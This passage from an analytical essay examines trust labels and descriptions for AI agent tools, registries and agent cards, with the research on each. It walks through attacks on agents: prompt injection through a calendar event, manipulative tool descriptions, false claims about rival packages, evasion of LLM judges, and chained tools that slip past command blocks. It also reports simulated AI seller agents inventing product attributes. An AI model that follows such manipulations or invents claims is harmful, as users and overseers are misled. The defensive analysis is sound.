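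The closest thing to a direct test is a calculation by Yao and colleagues, who paired each of 269 tools they had judged destructive with each of the 25 applications in their study. By default, 60.7% of these pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application asked before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involved destructive tools that were marked as safe and had no confirmation step of their own. When the researchers added destructive tools that their search software had missed, the 5.4% rose to at least 10.6%.

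Perhaps one destructive tool in ten is falsely labelled safe. This estimate may be too high, because the researchers counted sending a message as destructive, while the protocol contrasts "destructive" with "additive". A developer could reasonably argue that an email tool only adds an email. Two people who rechecked a sample also thought that a few of the actions counted as destructive were reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The figure also doesn't show why developers mislabelled their tools.

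By the same calculation, if all the applications followed the protocol's defaults, the share of pairs in which a harmless tool triggered a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, mainly because so many harmless tools lack the mark. These figures cover only harmless tools that the search software had wrongly suspected. At that rate, users would probably start approving the prompts without reading them.

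### What a claim of safety is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a host learns from a permissive hint. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tools are malicious and all 50 claim to be safe. Suppose also that 41.2% of the 950 honest tools make the same claim, which is the share of tools with any annotations in Afsar's sample. Then 391 honest tools and 50 malicious ones claim to be safe, so the claim raises the probability that a tool is malicious from 5% to about 11% (50/441).

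Afsar didn't report the contents of the annotations, so the true share of honest tools labeled safe could be higher or lower. In the census of remote servers, at least 52.8% of tools were labeled read-only, or 26.0% without Pipeworx. Using those shares instead gives probabilities of 9% and 17%.

Persuading more honest developers to annotate their tools would reduce the 11%, but not below 5%, the share of all tools that are malicious. It would reach 5% if every tool were labeled safe. As with TRUSTe's seal, the label is evidence of safety only if malicious tools carry it less often than honest ones. If reviewers forced the developers of four in five malicious tools to remove the label, only 10 of the 401 tools still labeled safe would be malicious. That is 2.5%, half the rate for all tools.

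### What the tool directories require

OpenAI and Anthropic can do such reviews because each runs a directory of approved tools for its chatbot. Both require annotations for listing. Anthropic's policy specifically mentions the read-only and destructive hints and the title. OpenAI asks developers to justify their values for the read-only, destructive and open-world hints when they submit an app.

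These rules give developers a reason to include the hints even where hosts ignore the defaults, since a developer who leaves them out may not get listed. But requiring a label is different from checking it, as Google's Data safety form shows. A reviewer can call a tool labeled read-only and see whether anything changes. This test will catch most honest mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a developer who runs the server on their own machines and can change the tool after approval without sending the directory anything new.

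The directories also have less power than Apple has over iPhone apps. Many hosts let users connect to unlisted servers, so a developer who fails the review loses only part of the audience. The threat of removal should matter most to established companies, which want the listing and have a reputation to protect.

### Proposed labels for returned data

The four hints describe a tool before anyone uses it, so they can't describe what a particular call returns, which might be a newsletter one time and a password-reset message the next. Results can already carry annotations for their intended audience, priority and time of last modification, but these don't cover how sensitive the data is or who wrote it.

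Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions and leak the private data. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. The attack can work even if none of the tools is malicious, so the host has to consider their labels together to detect the danger from them.

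Specification Enhancement Proposal 1913 (SEP-1913), a draft by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. A host could use them to detect when an agent has just read private data or a stranger's text, and to request approval before the agent sends anything out.

A sensitivity label that marks data as private is restrictive. A company that runs a mail server for its own staff has good reason to set the label truthfully, because the company suffers if its mail leaks. A firm that sells access to its tool has a weaker reason, since customers may prefer a competitor whose tool triggers fewer prompts. A malicious server would leave the label off but gain little by it, because it already holds the data it returns and could leak them without the agent's help.

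Trust labels have an advantage over most labels in this field because the likely attacker often doesn't write them. In the calendar attack, the attacker wrote the event, but the calendar's operator would write the label. The operator gains little by hiding that an outsider wrote the text, apart from sparing users some prompts. A malicious server, however, would mark its own planted instructions as trustworthy. A host can therefore accept "untrusted" from any server, but should accept "trusted" only from servers it has some other reason to believe.

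The same distinction applies to three smaller proposals. A server can use unsafeOutputHint and secretHint to warn that its output is unsafe or secret, but trustedHint lets it declare itself trusted, which is the claim most useful to a malicious server. A reader of Willison's newsletter suggested labels for whether a tool reads private data, sees untrusted content or can send data out. Honest developers would probably fill these in correctly, but the developer of a tool built to steal data would deny that it can send data out, so a host that needs certainty has to block the tool's network access itself.

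Another draft, SEP-1984, proposes a much larger set of annotations for corporate governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, one of the protocol's maintainers, objected to an early version because it wasn't clear how a client would behave differently after reading the annotations. The blog post makes this a general test and adds a second test, which is whether a label is still useful when nobody can trust it. A title passes the second test because the worst outcome is a misleading name on the screen, but a read-only mark from an unknown server fails it.

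Another active Model Context Protocol proposal, SEP-1862, would add a check before a tool is called. A tool that can read or delete files, depending on its inputs, now needs a label that covers the worst case, so users see a confirmation prompt even when it only reads. With a check before each call, the label could reflect what that call would do. The protocol's interest group on annotations, whose participants include Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, is considering whether labels should be allowed to change between calls in this way, but it can only make recommendations.

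More precise labels would reduce pointless prompts but would be harder to audit. A single deletion would no longer prove a label false, because a server that issues a new label before every call can give accurate labels to an auditor and false ones to other users. The auditor would need a record of the labels those users received.

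## Descriptions written to be chosen: tools, packages and agent cards

An AI agent that has to send an email may have dozens of suitable tools. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found 169 entries named "send_email" among 367,174 MCP tools. The agent usually can't see how a tool works, so it chooses by reading what each tool's developer wrote about it. Agents choose software packages and other agents in much the same way.

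A tool's description is a self-declared trust label in prose. Annotations can affect how closely a host supervises a tool, while the description affects whether an agent uses it. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) compares an agent's choice of skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) with the choices that direct users to apps and so affect an app's market share and revenue. A malicious developer also needs the agent to pick a tool before it can do harm. Most of what sellers write in a description is therefore permissive, and honest and dishonest sellers both have reason to exaggerate.

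### The keywords tag

Web search had this problem in the 1990s. The keywords meta tag is a line in a web page's code where the site's owner can list words that describe the page. Visitors don't normally see it, and many owners filled it with popular words that had little to do with their pages. In September 2009, Google (2009) explained that its web search ignored the tag completely and had done so for years because of this abuse. In Google's example, Bob adds the name of Alice's company to his own keywords tag, and Alice wonders whether to worry. She needn't, because the tag has no effect on ranking. Google has repeated this several times since, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Use The Meta Keywords Tag For Rankings?*

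Google sometimes shows the text of another tag, the description, under a search result, but doesn't use it for ranking either. A site owner who exaggerates there may win some clicks, but people who click can see the page for themselves.

Google could ignore the keywords tag because it had better evidence, including the page's text and the links from other sites. An agent choosing between two unfamiliar tools often has little information except what their providers wrote.

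### One added sentence

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a seller can gain from a tool's description. For each of 258 tasks from a standard test of tool use, they offered the model two tools that were identical except that one had an edited description. They ran every task with the tools in both orders, making 516 cases.

One edit added a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was 7.8 to 1. Combining several edits, including a usage example and claims of popularity, raised the ratios to 12.2 and 11.2. Testing the tools in both listing orders was essential because, when their descriptions were the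 same, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

The edits did users little harm in this experiment, since both tools worked equally well. But at one cent per call, the edited tool would earn $7.83 from every 1,000 tasks and its rival $1.05. The rival can add the same sentence for free, which would presumably restore the balance, but the sentence would then give the agent no information. An honest seller who refuses to add it loses customers, so every seller has a reason to add it.

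Faghih and colleagues doubt that developers can solve the problem by making models less sensitive to wording, because nothing ensures that a tool's description matches what the tool does. They suggest giving agents records of how each tool has behaved.

Later studies found similar effects for skills. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), agents chose between an original skill and a copy with a manipulated description. Every model tested chose the manipulated copy more than half the time, and two did so in over 80% of trials on average. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that, even without deliberate manipulation, models chose unevenly among equivalent tools. Rewording the models' instructions changed which tool they favoured but did not remove the bias.

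### Praise against facts

Wang, who also tested "Sponsored" labels on tools, ran preregistered experiments on praise in tool descriptions with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The praise combined superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements from unnamed experts and promises of delighted users, none of which anyone could check. It raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as a single superlative.

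For the two models, a boast that any seller could make helped a tool get chosen about as much as a fact that a buyer could verify. A seller with a better tool therefore gained little by giving evidence instead of boasting.

Praise could also lead agents to choose a tool that couldn't do the job, but only in some cases. When a tool's numeric limit was too low for the task, nano chose it in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with praise. For mini, the share rose from zero to 21%. The worst results came from a task with a 300 MB file and two tools with limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, perhaps because the model had to convert units. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much it was praised.

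In a test of five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Li and colleagues also found that a decisive fact determined which tool the models chose. When a request included a CC recipient and only one of two email tools could accept one, all five chose that tool, even when it was listed second. Praise seems to matter most when the facts don't settle the choice or the model has trouble comparing them.

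Registries can make the facts easier to compare. When Wang listed the tools' limits in separate fields and removed the praise, nano's share of correct choices on numeric limits rose from 49% to 88%. Most of the benefit came from weakening or removing the praise, since nano chose correctly in 84% of trials with ordinary prose and no praise. Warning the agent was less effective. In an exploratory study of five models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly changed its choices when warned that some tools came from commercial partners.

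Sellers would still fill in these fields and could lie in them too. But a false limit is easier to expose than false praise, because a tool falsely listed as accepting 2 GB files will fail the first time someone sends one.

Honest developers can also lose business over details unrelated to quality. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's address field from "to" to "recipient_id", models chose it over an otherwise identical tool only 1% to 10% of the time. But the models often preferred descriptions that explained a tool's inputs or results, so some of the text that gets a tool chosen is also useful to the agent.

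### A false sentence about a competitor

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied publishers who lie about a rival. They asked agents to choose between two software packages in 72 pairs of listings, modelled on four public package registries. The registry's own data, such as the date of the last release, favoured one package. The other package's description contained one false sentence about its rival, for instance that its developers had stopped maintaining it. The sentence gave the agent no instructions, and the publisher posted it openly under its own name.

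Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of the two main models in the study, chose the lying publisher's package in all 72 cases. Neither main model made that choice in 180 control trials without the false sentence. Thirteen other models chose it in 50.7% of 840 decisions, but their rates varied widely. Mistral Nemo chose it in 87.5% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 41.7% and GPT-5.5 in none, though the researchers gave the last two only 24 cases each because of the cost.

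False claims changed the agent's choices most often when it had nothing to check them against. In a shopping task where the agent had to choose by star rating, which it could read in the listing, false sentences changed at most 4 of 59 choices. In other shopping scenarios, a false claim that the rival product had been discontinued, which the agent couldn't check in the listing, changed 39 of 75 choices. Evidence didn't always protect the agent, though. When the researchers told Gemini to choose packages by two specific fields in the registry's data, it still chose the wrong one in 45 of 72 cases. In one reply, it quoted both release dates correctly but still followed the false sentence.

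### Telling the agent who is speaking

Louck and colleagues rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher, to remind the agent that it was only the seller's opinion. Gemini still chose the lying publisher's package in all 72 cases. It often repeated that the publisher had made the claim, then reasoned as if the claim were true. Adding a warning that nobody had verified statements about other packages reduced this to 51 cases, but it also changed 9.3% of choices between honest listings.

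The strongest version put a note around the false sentence with the publisher's name and an instruction not to base the choice on the claim. Only three of the 72 attacks then succeeded. In those three, the agent mistook the note for an official registry warning about the honest package, so the disclaimer made the false claim more credible.

Agents do respond to names in other settings. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of articles with the same meaning but different sources, and several models consistently favoured certain sources. Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect. Most of the models were small and are now old, but the larger ones had stronger preferences.

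Impostors could exploit these preferences, because models respond to how a name looks. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the organisation's X handle. A made-up name that resembles a trusted one might therefore do better than a genuine but unfamiliar handle. Tool sellers could exploit these preferences too. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 used a tool 1.43 times as often as an otherwise identical tool when the description added that Google had developed it. The same addition had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

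Labels that state how reliable a result is have had only a small effect. For *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Seoul National University altered web search results to contain plausible wrong answers. Across 14 models, agents repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

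The researchers then attached labels to the wrong results and instructed six of the models to take the labels into account.

| Label on the wrong search result | Average share of answers that repeated it |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability: high | 74.9% |
| Reliability: low | 70.3% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |

All six models relied on the results less when the label was "low" than when it was "high", so the label had some effect. But "low" is a restrictive label, which a tool's provider would seldom apply falsely, and agents still repeated seven in ten of the wrong answers with that label. Source names also mattered much less than in the work of Khan and colleagues, possibly because the models in that work chose between two sources, while an agent given a single answer has to look for an alternative.

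Yang and colleagues found cases where a model's reasoning contained doubts about the tool's result, or even contained the correct answer, before the model gave the user the wrong one. Across the search and calculation tests, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a wrong result. Instructing agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls slightly reduced their reliance on wrong search results, from 75.4% to 70.0%.

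A host that wants a "low" label to matter probably has to act on it in its own software, for example by requiring a second source before the agent can answer.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a listing is good evidence of who published it, which makes names more useful. If a description claims that Google developed a tool, a host can check whether the listing carries Google's signature and remove the claim if it doesn't.

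But a signature doesn't prove that the rest of the text is true. When Louck and colleagues attached a valid signature to the lying publisher's package, the agent still chose that package in 69 of 72 cases, compared with all 72 without the signature. In half of its replies, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the false sentence. The signature correctly identified the publisher, but the agent also treated it as evidence that the sentence was true.

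Signatures could therefore make agents easier to mislead if hosts simply show them to the model. A host could instead check the signature in its own software and use it only to confirm the publisher's identity.

### Who may make a claim

Louck and colleagues argue that a registry can block lies about competitors without finding out what is true. Their test is whether the publisher has *standing*, meaning that it is entitled to make claims about a given subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package, but not to announce that someone else's package has been abandoned.

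The rule considers the publisher *s*, the subject of the claim *u*, and the property *p* that the claim is about. A claim is admissible if

*s* = *u*, or *s* ∈ AUTHORITY(*p*).

AUTHORITY(*p*) lists who the registry allows to make claims about property *p* for any package. For a "deprecated" flag, it would contain the registry itself. If the publisher of package A writes that package B is no longer maintained, then *s* is A and *u* is B. The registry hasn't authorised A's publisher to make claims about other packages' maintenance, so the claim is inadmissible even if it is true.

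Registries already know who published each listing, so applying the rule is a simple lookup. Finding claims in ordinary prose is the difficult step, and the researchers used a language model for it. If the model finds an inadmissible claim, the system deletes the sentence containing it and lets the agent choose again.

Deleting the sentence stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded against the two main models. In a test with one of those models, it changed none of 348 choices between real, honest packages. Across the thirteen other models, 10.3% of successful attacks still led to the wrong package after the sentence was deleted. 6.6% still did when the researchers deleted the whole description, so some of these choices had little to do with the lie. One model, for example, often mistook the earlier of two release dates for the later one.

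The check rarely interfered with honest sellers, flagging 6 of 645 pairs of real listings (0.9%). Five of the six were software packages. Three of those did make claims about a competing package, and the other two were name-matching errors. A second language model flagged pairs at a similar rate on a shared set of 600, but both models flagged only two of the eight pairs that either one flagged. A registry can therefore predict roughly how many honest publishers will lose a sentence, but which ones will depends partly on the model it uses.

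An attacker who knew how the check worked could get past it. The researchers had a language model write 30 templates designed to evade detection, and 27 passed every time. But evading detection had made most of the templates too vague to persuade the agent. The 29 that the researchers tested on an agent changed only 6 of 348 choices.

A more serious risk is that the rule will suppress true warnings. A developer who finds a security hole in another package may not report it in a listing unless that developer is on the registry's list for security claims. Louck and colleagues recommend adding recognised security teams to that list. This would preserve those teams' warnings, but the registry would have to settle disputes and decide which teams to recognise.

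The standing rule admits anything a publisher writes about its own product, even if it is false. It would admit a false read-only label, an invented feature, or the sentence of praise that Faghih and colleagues tested. It would also admit the second sentence of the one attack that survived against the main models, because there the publisher made a claim about its own package.

Stricter rules about who may describe a tool wouldn't close this gap, because the provider usually knows the tool best and a registry can hardly forbid the provider to describe it. To catch a false claim of this kind, someone has to compare it with what the tool does.

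### Agent cards

Agent cards consist almost entirely of claims that providers make about their own services. They are part of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google released in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could find each other and share work. A provider publishes the card at a standard address on its website, with the agent's name, description, skills and technical details such as where to send a task. An agent with work to delegate can read several cards and choose a provider without any person looking at them.

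In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones. Two people independently read every card, agreed on 300, and settled the other ten by discussion. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included a statement that the agent should be the top recommendation for certain kinds of request.

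The researchers judged only the text of the cards and didn't test whether the agents did what their cards claimed. A card that listed false skills in neutral language would probably have counted as benign. The 282 cards are therefore those without visible signs of manipulation, much as the format checks on P3P policies counted policies without visible errors. The search would also have missed cards in private registries.

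Agent cards can carry an optional signature. The signature would help most if an attacker broke into a provider's website and replaced its card, because the attacker would also need the provider's private key to sign the new one. It wouldn't help against an attacker who registers a new domain and validly signs a dishonest card there.

### Language models as judges

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested whether language models could screen cards before an agent reads them. They had nine models judge the 310 real cards and compared the models' judgments with the human ones. The table groups suspicious and malicious cards as "untrustworthy".

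| Judge | Untrustworthy cards caught | Benign cards flagged | Share of flagged cards that were untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 64.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 25.9% |
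| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 17.8% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 17.6% |

The three judges that caught every untrustworthy card also flagged between 28% and 47% of the benign ones. The sample had only 28 untrustworthy cards, so a single card changes the share caught by 3.6 percentage points, and small differences in that share mean little. The differences in false alarm rates are much better established.

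False alarms would become a bigger problem if untrustworthy cards were rarer than the 9% in this sample. Suppose they made up 1% of 10,000 cards. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 would catch 89 of the 100 untrustworthy cards and flag about 495 benign ones, so 85% of the flagged cards would be benign.

The researchers also planted manipulations in copies of 60 benign cards, using ten kinds of attack on each. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and flagged one of the 60 originals. On another 260 cards, written from scratch by a language model, the share caught ranged from 92.3% for GPT-5.5 to 25.8% for Mistral Nemo. Exaggerated claims meant to improve a card's ranking, which look a lot like ordinary advertising, were among the harder manipulations for most judges to catch. In the model-written set, GPT-5.5 caught 86% of these claims, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57%, and Phi-4 and Mistral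 Nemo each caught 17%.

These cards weren't written by attackers who adapt to the judge. An author can test a draft on the same public models and reword it until it passes. An honest provider who doesn't think to do this may be flagged for enthusiastic marketing.

A false claim on an agent card needs no special wording, since "Translates contracts from German" reads the same whether or not the agent can do it. DCIChecker could compare MCP tools' descriptions with their code, but the agent behind a card usually runs on its provider's own machines, where outsiders can't inspect the code. They have to give it a German contract and check the translation.

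## Making false labels unprofitable or harmless

The deterrence condition compares the gain from an undetected lie (*g*) with the chance of detection (*p*), the sanction (*F*) and the cost of forging (*c*). For most agent tools today, *p*, *F* and *c* are all close to zero. Some proposals would raise these values through customer complaints, inspections, signatures or deposits. Others would have the host limit what a tool can do, which lowers *g*.

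### Reputation from complaints

A marketplace can't test every claim its sellers make, but it does receive complaints from dissatisfied customers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CARP, a rule that lowers a seller's reputation based only on complaints. Sellers with worse reputations sell less, so the rule raises *F*, while *p* depends on how often misled customers complain.

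The researchers tested CARP in a simulated market where AI agents wrote product listings for 3,350 real brands. Each agent saw only some of its product's true attributes and could invent others. Even when told to list only genuine attributes, agents under competitive pressure invented attributes in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model. This result may understate how well honesty instructions work, because the prompts that created the pressure also weakened those instructions. One prompt made beating competitors the agent's only objective, and another told it to "ignore generic disclaimers".

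After each round of sales, CARP subtracts a penalty *P* from the seller's reputation:

*P* = *c*(1 + *λr*) max(0, *D* − *τ*).

- *r* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, which the seller sees as a rating of up to five stars.
- *D* is the complaint rate in that round.
- *τ* is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake.
- *λ* sets how much more severely the rule treats sellers with good reputations.
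- *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty. It is unrelated to the forging cost in the deterrence condition.

With *c* = 1, *λ* = 3.6 and *τ* = 0.075, a seller with a complaint rate of 0.20 is 0.125 above the forgiven rate. The penalty is 0.125 × 4.24 = 0.53 if the seller's reputation is 0.9, and 0.125 × 2.08 = 0.26 if it is 0.3. A seller whose complaint rate stays below 0.075 receives no penalty.

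The penalty rises with reputation because the researchers assume that customers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. A *λ* of 3.6 fits a market in which customers misled by a seller with no reputation are 4.6 times as likely to complain as those misled by a top-rated one. The researchers assumed this ratio and did not measure it.

### What the penalty achieved

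In the simulation, CARP did better than the other penalty rules at protecting buyers and honest sellers together. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a flat penalty for every complaint and 96% under two established reputation rules. But all the AI sellers in this comparison also used a reflection step called SPARC. Whenever a seller's reputation fell, SPARC gave the agent a note saying that its last change to the listing was hurting it and should be reversed.

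In a second experiment, the penalty alone barely changed how much the agents fabricated, and an irrelevant note inserted at the same moments had almost no effect either. Combining the penalty with a version of SPARC that kept its note in place reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in two open models and by 17 and 34 points in two closed ones.

CARP can still protect buyers from an agent that keeps lying, because the agent sells less, but it may not deter the lie. SPARC runs on the seller's side, and a seller who profits from lying has no reason to install it. The deterrence condition assumes that a provider notices the sanction and connects it to the lie, which these agents mostly failed to do without help. A person supervising the agent might make the connection, but the simulation had no such person and lasted only six rounds.

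CARP also depends on misled customers complaining more often than satisfied ones. A liar who calculates perfectly can fabricate just often enough to stay below the forgiven rate. This did little harm in the basic setting, where the misled rate was 2.3%, but the rate rose to 12.5% when mistaken complaints were four times as common. For some agent tools, misled users may complain no more than satisfied ones. If an email tool secretly copies every message to the tool's developer, the emails still arrive and the user sees no reason to complain.

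The simulation covers mistaken complaints but not malicious ones. By the formula above, a competitor who used fake complaints to push an honest seller's complaint rate to 20% would reduce that seller's reputation from 0.9 to about 0.37 in one round, before any recovery. A dishonest seller with a ruined reputation could also start over under a new name, if new names are easy to get.

### Checking tools before listing them

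Audits raise *p*. Shi and colleagues developed DCIChecker, which compares MCP tools' descriptions with their code, and they want registries to run such a check before accepting a new server. This would catch some false labels before anyone relied on them, but only if the checking software is accurate.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five programs on the same 100 MCP servers and tried to reproduce the reported problems on isolated virtual machines.

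| Program | Problems reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP (the researchers' own) | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| A language model given the raw code | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Cisco's scanner was set to check whether each tool's code matched its description, which is the check most relevant to false labels. In one of its two reports, the scanner misread an ordinary use of an access key, and the other report concerned code that no tool exposed. If the 754 tools on the 100 servers had inaccurate descriptions at the rate DCIChecker found in its own sample, about 75 would be inaccurate. Cisco's scanner therefore probably missed many, although the two programs may define a mismatch differently.

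SCAN-MCP achieves a much better result, but on a different task. It looks for flaws that an attacker could exploit in an honest provider's server, and Zha and colleagues explicitly assume that the server isn't malicious.

False alarms are a problem on a larger scale too. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing scanners rate 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were correct. A warning that applies to nearly every server conveys almost no information. If 5% of servers were dangerous and the scanners caught all of them, a warning would raise the probability that a server is dangerous from 5% to only 5.2%.

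The accuracy of automated code scans depends heavily on the type of fault. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers for suspicious patterns and checked a sample of the alerts by hand. Alerts about loosely specified software dependencies were correct 93% of the time, but alerts about command injection, in which an attacker gets a tool to run the attacker's commands, were correct only 17% of the time. A registry could safely automate its response to the dependency alerts but not to the command injection alerts.

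Using several scanners doesn't solve the problem, because they disagree. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills for the OpenClaw agent. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would remove 24,148 (39%), while blocking only those that all three flagged would remove 446 (0.7%). Scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), the malware service VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious. Another scanner, SkillSpector, flagged 6.8% of those but 75.3% of the skills judged suspicious.

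Inaccurate audits also limit how large *F* can be, because some penalties fall on innocent providers. Confirming a problem by running the tool is slower but more reliable than scanning for it. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tests suspected flaws this way and raised no false alarms on a set of harmless servers, though it missed types of flaw it wasn't designed to find. A registry could scan everything quickly and penalise providers only for problems it had reproduced.

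### Hidden code and later changes

Auditors can't read the code of roughly half of registry servers, because those servers run only on their providers' machines. A dishonest provider can make its server behave well whenever a request looks like a test. The server may also disappear before anyone can retest it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 41.6% of the internet-reachable servers confirmed in one round of testing had disappeared by the next, within three days.

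Even if the code is public, an audit covers only the version the auditor examined. Kraishan found that 51.1% of 8,900 registry servers with more than one version had changed their description, software packages or internet address between versions. In 370 cases, a server's tools moved to a different host while its name in the registry stayed the same. Most of these were probably routine migrations, but the protocol doesn't notify applications already using the server that it has moved. Neither the applications nor the registry can distinguish a migration from a takeover. These figures exclude changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions.

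The 51.1% covers only servers that had published several versions. Those that changed make up about 21% of the whole registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% changed their description. Auditing the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about a fifth of the new description changes among already-known servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash (a short code computed from the text) changes, and regularly sweeping the full registry. This seems manageable, since only about 39 descriptions changed per day in the last month of the study.

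A dishonest provider can change a tool without changing its description. If the tool runs on the user's computer, the host can store a hash of the software package and refuse any other version until someone has reviewed it, as Kraishan suggests. This doesn't work for tools on a remote server, because the host has no package to check.

### Signed approval

Attestation can make it harder to get a false claim accepted, or increase the penalty for being caught making one. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a check used in Enclawed, a platform for AI agents. An MCP server publishes a short signed statement of how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before calling any tool, the host verifies the signature against its own list of trusted signers, each of whom can approve servers only up to a certain level. A provider can't approve its own server unless the host already trusts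 its key, so a liar has to deceive a signer or steal a key, which raises *c*.

The host also keeps a list of the tools it may use on each server. In Metere's main example, an agent can search a Gmail account and draft messages, but the host refuses a request to delete everything, even if the server offers a tool for it. Google hasn't published a signed statement in this format, so the protection comes from the host's own list. Metere acknowledges that an approved server can still misbehave through the tools the host allows.

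*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) proposes something similar for agents, as part of a directory called the NANDA index. Each agent would have an AgentFacts file, in which outside issuers, such as companies or certification bodies, sign claims about what the agent can do. The paper calls this a move "from self-advertising to audited metadata". Issuers could revoke a claim, and some credentials would expire within five minutes. An agent caught lying could therefore lose its endorsement almost immediately with everyone who relies on that issuer, which raises *F*.

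How much this helps depends on what the issuers check and who pays them, as with TRUSTe's seals.

### Deposits

A provider could also put down a deposit and forfeit it if an audit proves a label false. This makes it harder to escape a bad reputation by changing names, because a provider who abandons a name also loses the deposit. However, deposits don't make false labels easier to detect, and how large a deposit needs to be depends on how often audits catch them.

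In the earlier example of a lie worth 100, audits that catch 2% of liars require a sanction of 4,900. At 5% interest, tying up a deposit that large costs an honest provider 245 a year, on top of any losses from false alarms. If audits catch 20% of liars, a deposit of 400 is enough, and the interest falls to 20 a year. Deposits are therefore affordable mainly where audits are fairly good. An honest provider eventually gets a deposit back, unlike an entry fee, but a hobbyist may not have 4,900 to deposit.

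ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would create public registries of agents' identities, customers' feedback and the results of outside checks. A program on the blockchain could hold deposits and pay them out automatically under agreed rules. But it can't detect whether a tool deleted a file on somebody's computer, so a person or another program has to report this, and the accuracy of those reports determines *p*. The number of agents in such a registry would be weak evidence that it deters lying. Better evidence would be cases in which providers lost deposits or customers because of false claims.

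### Limits set by the host

A host can make many false labels nearly worthless by controlling what a tool can do. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) proposes SAMOS, a system whose labels list the network addresses, files and programs each tool needs. Whoever installs a tool can turn this list into restrictions on the container, the isolated environment where the tool runs. If the developer of a data-stealing tool declares that it needs no network access, the container blocks the network and the theft fails.

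Under this arrangement, the label works as a request for permission. If developers understate what their tools do, the tools don't work, so developers are only tempted to ask for too much, and the host can see and refuse such a request. In the deterrence condition, *g* falls towards zero for any lie about an ability that the host controls.

Restrictions of this general kind are already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 16 of 21 agent products let users set boundaries, such as which folders or services an agent may use.

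The method can't confine a remote server, because the provider controls the machine it runs on. It also can't remove an ability the tool needs. An email tool has to be able to send messages, so a malicious one can still send them to the wrong person.

Restricting each tool separately can also miss dangerous combinations. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as deleting files. An attacker can use the first tool to write a script containing the blocked command, then use the second to run the script. The researchers reproduced 19 attacks that used a sequence of tools, and the last tool never caused the harm when they ran it alone.

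### Labels that follow the data

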